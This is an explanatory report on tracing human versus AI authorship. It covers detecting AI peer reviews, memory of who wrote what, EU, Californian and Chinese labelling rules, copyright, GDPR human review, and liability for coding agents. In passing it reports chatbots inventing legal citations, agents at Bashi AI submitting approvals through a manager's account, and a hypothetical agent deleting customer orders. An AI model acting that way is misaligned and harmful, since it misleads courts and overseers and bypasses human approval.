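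The researchers started with 12,660 human reviews, nearly all from before 2022. Three language models polished reviews, expanded short human criticisms into full reviews, or wrote new reviews from the paper alone. The researchers then classified the insight in each sentence as human, AI, or, if the model had added substance to a human's point, hybrid.

The researchers' system had an F1 of 92% to 94% on the original sentences. To remove clues from style, they then had GPT-4o rewrite the AI-worded test sentences as short, plain statements. F1 fell to between 66% and 68%, which shows that much of the initial success had come from the wording. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the researchers did not rewrite the human-worded sentences, and the difference in style may still have helped the system.

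Some difference in content probably remains. Of the human insights, 28.0% relied on knowledge from outside the paper, such as earlier research, compared with 2.7% of the AI ones. Another 28.9% relied on the reviewer's own experience, compared with 11.1% of the AI ones. Most of the AI insights (83.1%) repeated something in the paper or were so generic that they could have been written without reading it. But 39.9% of the human insights were like that too, so a reviewer who makes an ordinary remark can easily look like an AI. The models also had only the paper, so a chatbot that searches the literature before reviewing might produce many more points that look human.

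The system was weakest where human and AI contributions alternate, because it relied heavily on neighbouring sentences. Its score on the original wording was 0.96 when the sentences on either side had the same kind of source, and 0.53 when they had different kinds. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4o for many of the labels and left out AI reviews that a person had later edited. The results are useful for research into what human reviewers add, but they don't justify using such a system to decide who deserves credit for a particular point.

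### What reviewers infer from a pull request

Code reviewers seldom have a record of who wrote each line. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports, drawing on earlier research, that reviewers infer authorship from the pull request's description, tests and commits, from how the contributor behaves, and from signs that somebody adapted the code by hand. The paper's own survey asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they treat pull requests they perceive as AI-written, but it didn't test whether those perceptions were right.

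Inferring that AI wrote a pull request can hurt the contributor's chances of approval. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human one. These figures are self-reported. In an experiment the paper cites, 385 developers judged proposed code revisions labeled as human or AI work, and the label had no clear effect on which revisions they accepted.

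Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a pull request to an open-source media player was AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits had no AI labels. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, though they had no more evidence than the maintainer did. The public evidence can't settle the dispute.

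The maintainer didn't need to settle it, since a project can refuse any change that is too large to review. A companion paper on the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that AI authorship alone was not a reason for rejection. Respondents wanted a limited change, reasons that fitted the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. Reviewers can ask this of every contributor, including those they suspect of using AI, but suspicion alone doesn't justify accusing someone of lying.

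People's impressions of who wrote a text are no more reliable. Earlier studies cited by Zindulka and colleagues found that people did little better than chance at identifying AI-generated text, particularly if they rarely used AI.

### What authors remember

The memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, described earlier, gives reasons for caution about relying on an author's own account. The table shows how accurately participants remembered who came up with each idea, how confident they were, and how often they were right about who wrote the sentence.

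| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Confidence about the idea (0–100) | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

Whenever an AI had been involved, participants remembered the source of the wording better than the source of the idea. Asking how sure they were would not have helped much in working out where an idea came from. When the idea came from the participant and the wording from the AI, or the reverse, people who were wrong about the idea's source were about as confident as people who were right.

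The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Among the items that participants recognised, it estimated that they remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas but 60% of the time for sentences. So people who forget the source tend to claim the idea as their own and credit the AI with the wording.

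People who seem to remember which text they wrote are sometimes inferring it from the text itself. When asked how they had decided, 58.2% of participants mentioned features of the writing, such as tone, grammar or length. Outside readers use the same sort of clues, and these clues would be less useful if an AI imitated the author's style.

The experiment used one-sentence answers to set problems, and participants who worked with the chatbot had to paste in its output and could edit it only by deleting parts. People might remember an important report better than these short answers. Their memory might also be worse after rewriting an AI draft several times, which the experiment didn't allow. An author's recollection is a reasonable starting point for finding better evidence, such as saved chats, but if the chats contradict it, the author may simply have forgotten.

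## When does the law require people to say what an AI wrote?

Detection software and authors' memories are unreliable, so readers often depend on someone telling them that an AI was involved. Several governments now require this disclosure in some cases. The most detailed rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act.

### The two duties in Article 50

According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, companies that put AI systems on the market ("providers") must mark their systems' audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that the output was generated or altered by AI. The duty doesn't apply where a system only performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially change what the user gave it.

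The other duty falls on the "deployer", a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real things and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose AI-made or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has both gone through human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or company.

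This exemption covers text only. If a newspaper publishes a realistic AI picture of a flooded street, it has to label the picture even if an editor checked it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) attributes this extension to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. The extension didn't cover the deployers' duty. According to the European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, nobody has to label content generated before August, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

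Much of the mixed work described so far is outside these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) exclude source code from the marking duty, including comments that are an integral part of it. The address-checking function that the chatbot wrote therefore didn't need to be marked. An agent's clicks in a browser don't need to be marked either, because they don't count as content. A student who uses a chatbot for an essay is presumably not a deployer, since personal, non-professional use is excluded. A company's internal documents don't need a visible label because the company hasn't published them.

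The guidelines also say that marking focuses on how content came into being, "not on who created the content", and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. Providers also don't have to keep a full history of later changes, so even perfect compliance would leave most questions about who did what unanswered.

### What counts as human review

In explaining the exemption for reviewed text, the Commission's guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, including at least a fact-check, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control requires someone, such as an editor-in-chief, who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval isn't enough. In one of the guidelines' examples, a website doesn't qualify because a second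 AI system reviews and edits its AI-written articles and a human editor then gives them only a superficial grammar check.

If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. For example, if an editor approved an article at noon and an AI tool rewrote its opening at one o'clock to attract more readers, the newspaper would have to label the article or have someone review it again.

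The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Companies can also rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary set of commitments published on 10 June. Independent experts drew it up, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way and may get more requests for information.

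The Code requires AI companies to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Images, audio, video and text in document files generally need both a watermark and signed metadata. For publishers, the Code specifies a visible label with the letters "AI", and they can add whether an AI generated the content or only modified it. They may label just the part of a text that the AI produced.

The Code requires much less evidence about human review. Signatories that want to use the exemption must have a policy that includes:

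- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility;
- an overview of the procedures and staff they use to make sure that review happens before publication.

They don't have to document the review of each individual text. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law can apply their existing procedures. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, describes the exemption as requiring "genuine, documented" review. That is sensible advice to a client, but the Code doesn't require documentation for each article.

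### An AI's article and a person's translation

Suppose a newspaper has Claude write an entire article about a town council's decision. An editor checks the facts, corrects one figure and approves the article, and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it. The newspaper can then publish it without a label. If a reporter there writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation has a machine-readable mark, as Claude's translations generally do.

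Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, concludes from cases like these that the law and the way Anthropic complies with it produce opposite results. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the AI-written article has the watermark too. The editor's review removes only the newspaper's duty to tell readers, so Anthropic must still mark the text. Stan's proofread email is also a weaker example than the translation, because proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect.

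The EU apparently doesn't require the mark on the translation. The Commission's guidelines exempt AI translations from marking as minor alterations, along with spelling corrections and format changes. Claude's translations are marked anyway because Anthropic applies the watermark in the model itself, whatever the user asks for.

The guidelines are less clear about whether a translation needs a visible label. They list an AI-supported translation of a human-written article among the texts that are exempt from this label because a person has reviewed them. The translation wouldn't need an exemption if translating didn't count as altering the text. An unreviewed translation of a news article therefore seems to need a visible label but no machine-readable mark, which is hard to justify.

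The table shows how these rules apply to several texts, assuming that each is long enough to watermark and that all but the novel inform the public on a matter of public interest.

| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? | Is Claude's watermark likely to be detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes an article, and an editor reviews it | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI writes an article, and nobody reviews it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
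| AI writes an article, an editor reviews it, and AI then rewrites the opening | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reporter writes an article, and AI corrects the grammar | No | Probably not | Perhaps not |
| A reporter writes an article, AI translates it, and an editor reviews the translation | No | No | Yes |
| A reporter writes an article, AI translates it, and nobody reviews the translation | No | Apparently yes | Yes |
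| AI writes a fantasy novel | Yes | No | Yes |

The newspaper's readers would see no label on either the AI's article or the reviewed translation of the reporter's article, and they probably couldn't check the watermark. The guidelines say that providers must make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content, but the Code lets providers restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts. A fact-checker with access to Anthropic's detector would probably get a positive result for both articles, and the results wouldn't show that a person had written one of them.

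### Should review remove the label?

The case for the exemption is that readers mainly need to know whether someone has checked an article and takes responsibility for it. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that a text's AI origin is no indication of its accuracy, and that a label can discredit careful work and lead people to trust whatever is unlabelled. They describe a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while its editors choose, rewrite and check everything. It isn't obvious which of those steps a label on the finished article would refer to.

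The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check facts, since they don't have to label the articles they check. If every article written with any AI help needed a label, labels might soon be so common that readers would ignore them.

However, Germani and Spitale's argument supports only part of the exemption. They want people who use AI to be open about how they used it and to verify the result. Article 50 lets a publisher verify the result without disclosing how it used AI.

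The exemption also fits poorly with the label's stated purpose. According to the Code's introduction to the labelling rules, disclosure is meant only to show that content is artificial or that an AI altered it, not whether it is trustworthy. Reviewing an article can make it more trustworthy, but an AI still wrote it. A reader who wants to know that, perhaps to support a newspaper that employs reporters, can't learn it from the editor's approval.

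The more serious problem is that a newspaper could drop the label after a nominal review as easily as after a real one. The guidelines forbid this, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a review was nominal. Suppose an editor approves 60 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day. That leaves eight minutes for each, which is very little time to check the facts of a council decision. The newspaper could still produce everything the Code requires, because it has a policy and a named editor. A record that someone approved a piece of work is poor evidence that they examined it, as Bashi AI's approval records showed for software, and here there may not even be a record for each article.

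Similarly, a regulator couldn't tell from the published article whether the AI rewrote the opening before or after the editor approved it. Only a version history or an edit log could establish that, and the Code's rules on review don't require either.

On balance, the exemption is reasonable where a publisher actually checks its articles, but the Code makes it too easy to claim. Signatories may record details of the review and of the AI's role, but they don't have to. A one-line note for each article, naming who checked it and which facts they verified, would take a newsroom little effort.

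### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day as Article 50, after legislators postponed it from January 2026. It covers only images, video and audio, and only providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems make, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. Because the Act doesn't cover text, it doesn't require a mark or label on the newspaper's AI-written article, even if no editor has read it.

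China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as pictures, sound and video. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks, but it must first explain the user's own labelling duties and must keep a log for at least six months.

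Chinese platforms also have to check what people post, and the label depends on the evidence:

| Evidence the platform has | Label it must add |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

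This conveys uncertainty better than a plain "AI" label. The last row is risky because a platform that looks for traces of AI in the text itself will sometimes wrongly suspect a person's own work, as the false alarms of AI detectors suggest.

China's measures don't exempt text that an editor has reviewed. If the newspaper posted its AI-written article on a Chinese platform, it would have to declare the AI's role, which it could lawfully leave out in Paris or Los Angeles.

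### Copyright and human authorship

In the United States, copyright protects only what a human has authored, and anyone who registers a work has to disclose the AI's share. A watermark doesn't settle who authored a work, and Anthropic says its own watermark has no bearing on ownership or authorship.

The simplest case is a work with no human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so that ruling stands. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but the appeals court didn't decide that question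 because he had raised it too late.

Most people who use AI do claim to be the author, and the Copyright Office set out its position on them in a January 2025 report on whether AI output can have copyright. It distinguishes several kinds of human contribution:

- **Prompts.** With current tools, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result. The Office tried a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system followed some of the instructions, but it also chose the cat's breed and pose, and added an out-of-place human hand. Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, in the Office's view, because the user is still choosing among results that the system composed.
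- **A person's own material.** If someone gives the system their own drawing and it is still recognisable in the output, they keep the copyright in that part.
- **Selection and arrangement.** A person can own a creative arrangement of AI-made parts without owning the parts. In 2023 the Office protected the text and layout of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its individual AI-generated images.
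- **Editing.** Changes that are creative enough get protection, while the AI material underneath does not.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests the Copyright Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen says he used at least 624 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register the picture because he wouldn't exclude the parts Midjourney had generated from his claim. Allen sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024, and the case was still undecided in early 2026. His best argument is that so many rounds of revision express his own vision. The Office replies that knowing what you want and recognising it when it appears is different from creating it.

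Guidance that the U.S. Copyright Office issued in March 2023 requires applicants to identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, exclude it from the claim, and briefly describe what the human contributed. Someone who knowingly leaves this out can lose the benefits of registration. The Office generally relies on what applicants tell it, so an honest mistake may go unnoticed. Because copyright protects expression and not ideas, applicants need to remember who wrote the words, not who had the ideas. In Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment, people were better at remembering who had written a sentence than who had supplied the idea behind it.

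Copyright law treats the newspaper's two articles the opposite way. The AI-written article needed no label because the editor had checked its facts, but checking facts and correcting one figure isn't authorship, so a rival could probably copy almost all of it freely in the United States. The reporter's Portuguese article is fully protected, and anyone who copied the English translation would probably be copying her expression too, even though Claude chose every English word.

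Similarly, the developer with the address-checking function can claim copyright in the lines she wrote, if they are creative enough, but probably not in the rest. If she sued a competitor for copying the function, the competitor could use a commit trailer crediting the chatbot as evidence that no human wrote most of the code. A company that relies on copyright to protect its software therefore has a reason to leave AI labels off its commits, although it would still have to disclose the AI's share if it registered the code.

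## Who is legally responsible when a person approves an AI's work?

Unlike copyright, which depends on who composed a work, legal responsibility more often depends on who decided to use it. A signature is usually good evidence of that decision. Data protection law is an exception, giving people extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, such as refusing them a loan or a job. Companies could easily avoid granting those rights if an employee's click were enough for the decision to count as human.

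### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Article 22 would cover an AI that rejects a job applicant, but not the chatbot that wrote the address-checking function, because writing code isn't a decision about a person.

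The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA explained its scoring only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

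The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also saw that the law could be circumvented if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA then wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

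The ruling moved the decision to an earlier step, but it didn't settle what a bank employee would have to do for a refusal to count as human. It rests on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a lender whose staff often depart from the scores might get a different result, and would want statistics to show that they do. A high rate of agreement would be ambiguous, as it is when people approve an AI agent's commands.

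The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed human review more directly in April 2023, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber's software flagged the drivers and two members of its risk team made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, they also had to consider other facts. The court still treated three of the deactivations as solely automated, because Uber hadn't explained how the employees influenced the result and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver first, which made real human intervention plausible. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

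One conversation with the driver was therefore enough, although two employees and a written policy were not. An interview doesn't prove that anyone weighed the driver's answers, but it is at least evidence that a person did something the software couldn't have done by itself.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026, but that position isn't law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

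### The UK and California define human involvement

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", which covers decisions where the human review is only symbolic. This rule comes from section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

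The consequences are milder than in the EU. For most personal data, a company may now make solely automated decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have objected but never looked at it.

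The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted detailed criteria for human review of automated decisions. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the automated decision-making (ADM) system and its limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer has to review every decision before the company applies it, so spot checks aren't sufficient. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as review. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes this guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice.

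The ICO has also examined how employers use automated tools to choose job applicants. Most employers said the tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw suggested otherwise. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

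Suppose the manager reads ten green applications carefully and invites those people to interviews, then rejects 80 red ones at a glance. The recruitment system will probably log 90 decisions by the same person. Under the ICO's interpretation, ten of those decisions were human and 80 were automated, but such a log wouldn't show which were which.

California sets a similar test in its definition of the technology. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the rules, which apply when a business uses a system to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions. A decision has human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking,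 Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that decisions with this level of human involvement fall outside the rules. The CPPA, the state's privacy agency, says that the rules cover AI too. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### What the record would have to contain

The tests differ in what a company would need to prove that a person had decided:

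| Rule | When a signed decision counts as automated | Evidence that would help the company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, SCHUFA ruling | An automated score plays a "determining role" | How often staff depart from the score, and what else they consider |
| GDPR, Uber ruling | The company can't explain how its reviewers affected the result | What the reviewers examined besides the software's findings, or a conversation with the person |
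| UK, general rule | No meaningful human involvement | Who reviewed each case, when, what they considered, and whether they could change the result |
| UK, intelligence services | No opportunity for a human to influence the result | Somebody had that opportunity |
| California | The reviewer lacks the knowledge or authority, or doesn't analyse the output | Training, authority, and an analysis of the output in this case |

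The last column is mostly an inference from the tests. Of these rules and guidance, only the ICO's guidance expressly tells companies to record how the human was involved. But the GDPR requires companies to show that they handle personal data lawfully, so missing evidence is likely to hurt the company, as it did Uber.

An approval record like GitHub's would satisfy most of the test for the intelligence services but would be far from satisfying the other tests. It might not even prove that a person was present, since agents at Bashi AI submitted approvals through a manager's account.

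The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. This helps to show that reviewers have real power, but it leaves out every case where the reviewer agreed with the AI. The toolkit therefore also recommends recording what reviewers considered in making their final decisions, although an AI could write those notes as easily as it writes code reviews.

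It also suggests that employers should give reviewers a manageable number of cases and can test them with deliberately misleading information. Both suggestions are harder to satisfy with paperwork. The underlying concern dates back to at least 2019, when Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* described the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

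### The person who signs

Lawyers can't escape responsibility for a court filing they signed by saying that an AI wrote it. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A lawyer who says they barely read the AI's draft is admitting that they failed to meet this requirement.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and drafted a filing that cited court decisions the chatbot had invented. A colleague signed it without checking the citations. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000.

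In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to add citations to motions that a colleague had drafted. Some of the cited cases didn't exist. The colleague hadn't checked the additions, and neither had the head of their team, whose name was also on the motions. A federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She didn't punish their firm.

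Two months later, a California appeals court made the rule explicit in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, when it fined a lawyer $10,000 over invented quotations. It said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whether it comes from generative AI or anywhere else. A court can therefore discipline the person who filed a false citation without establishing who wrote it. Finding out who used the AI is still useful because it can reveal others who share the blame.

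### The company that uses the AI

Professional discipline doesn't compensate people harmed by the mistake. They will usually sue the company, which is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. Companies might try to avoid liability by arguing that the AI, not an employee, caused the harm.

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. This law, Assembly Bill 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law, which Krell wrote, as a simple guardrail that will still work as the technology changes.

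The law doesn't make a company liable for everything its AI does. The person suing still has to prove a case under ordinary rules, such as the existing duty of care described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. The company can argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

Suppose an AI agent at an online shop deletes 300 customers' orders, and a customer sues over the loss. The shop can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could argue that the customer's order had already failed for another reason, or that the agent's vendor had concealed a known fault. A log of the agent's commands would help with both arguments. The rule against the autonomy defence matters most when nobody approved the deletion, because the defence would have been weak anyway if an employee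 had approved it.

### The company that makes the AI

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume either or both if the evidence is unusually technical, and it can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows.

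Under the Directive, a human approval gives the manufacturer little protection, because its liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If defective diagnostic software misses a tumour and a doctor carelessly approves the result, the patient can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

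However, the Directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company couldn't use it to recover the value of deleted business orders. The Directive's introductory text also excludes information, including bare source code, from what counts as a product. A faulty function in a chatbot's answer is therefore a doubtful basis for a claim against the chatbot's maker. If the developer's company builds that function into an app and sells it, the company is the app's manufacturer, whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty line.

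### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must automatically log events during use, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The design must allow people to oversee the system effectively and override it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

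These duties are close to the UK's criteria for meaningful involvement, but the required logs mainly concern the system. A recruitment tool's log could contain every score it gave without recording what the manager read. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people generally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The log must identify them, but it doesn't show how carefully they checked the match.

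These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a new timetable agreed in May delays them until 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, they start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an employer that wants to prove a person chose its staff can't rely on the AI Act to ensure that the evidence exists.

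Coding agents may never have to meet these requirements because, as Farrag and Saber point out, the Act does not classify them as high-risk. For software, responsibility for checking AI output comes largely from contracts.

### Contracts that assign a check nobody records

Farrag and Saber's study of those contracts drew on 121 archived items, including 18 policy documents from seven providers and documentation for Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers followed a change through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the code, and compared the documentation and the terms at each step.

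None of the terms mentions approving or merging a change in the programming sense. They generally leave the checking to users, and Cursor's do so even though one of its products can approve changes. This can be consistent, because a customer can delegate the evaluation to Cursor's product and remain responsible for it, just as an employer can delegate work to staff. But the resulting approval doesn't show whether a person or the product made the judgement.

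Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation that would show whether users had done this checking, but their own retest is a reason for some caution. They had made eight other claims that something was missing from the documentation, and readers who hadn't made those claims refuted five. For example, they first found no rule in Claude Code's documentation that stops a merge, but another reader later found a page saying that its automatic mode blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved.

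The claim about missing records wasn't one of those eight. Other readers rechecked the documents and confirmed it, but Farrag and Saber themselves suggest weighing it against the survival rate of three in eight. The claim is more believable than that rate alone would suggest because it also fits what Bashi AI's records showed in practice.

Seven months after a merge, a GitHub pull request normally still shows which account approved the change, so only the basis for the approval is missing. The paper goes too far in claiming that the published record shows neither who endorsed the change nor on what basis, on the grounds that GitHub's audit log keeps events for only 180 days.

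These contracts divide responsibility between the provider and its customer, but an injured outsider has not agreed to their terms. The Product Liability Directive expressly prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to the people the directive protects. The study found no actual dispute whose outcome depended on a missing record, so it is unknown how much missing records will matter in court.

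### Does a human signature put the blame in the right place?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

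In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a job that people are bad at, in which one person had to stay alert while a machine did nearly all the driving.

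Farrag and Saber see a similar risk in coding agents, where the commit can name the agent as the author while the terms hold the user responsible. They add that a reviewer's control often depends on how somebody configured the software, not on the reviewer's skill or attention. They found 15 mechanisms that force a check before work proceeds, and vendors describe 13 of them as mechanisms customers can turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass. However, the "user" in these terms is ordinarily a company, so the terms don't show that an individual reviewer will be blamed.

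The usual reply to Elish is that holding one human signatory responsible gives that person a reason to check the work. If responsibility were shared among the developer, the reviewer, the employer and the AI company, each could assume that another had found the mistakes. A lawyer who knows that a false citation could end their career has a strong reason to look up every citation. The rule is also easy to apply, because it works even when nobody can determine which words the AI wrote.

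This is persuasive for court filings, where a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes and can refuse to sign. Even there, the threat of punishment does not always deter lawyers. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* chose a harsher penalty partly because fines and public embarrassment had evidently not stopped others from filing invented cases.

The reply is much weaker when the person signing off lacks the time, information or authority to disagree. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session. Stronger penalties might have made them more careful at first, but wouldn't have made a long series of prompts less tiring.

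Holding the person who signs off responsible is therefore fairest where the law also requires the employer to make a real review possible, which is the aim of the ICO's advice on authority and caseloads. An employer that gives a recruiter 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day allows 72 seconds for each. That employer has largely decided how carefully the applications will be read, so it, not the recruiter, should answer to the rejected applicants.

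## Do rules that depend on the author survive copy and paste?

A court can fine a lawyer over an invented citation without finding out whether a person or a chatbot invented it. An author-dependent rule treats human and AI work differently, so the people applying it need to know which they are looking at. But they usually have only a record to go by, so in practice the rule covers whatever the record attributes to an AI.

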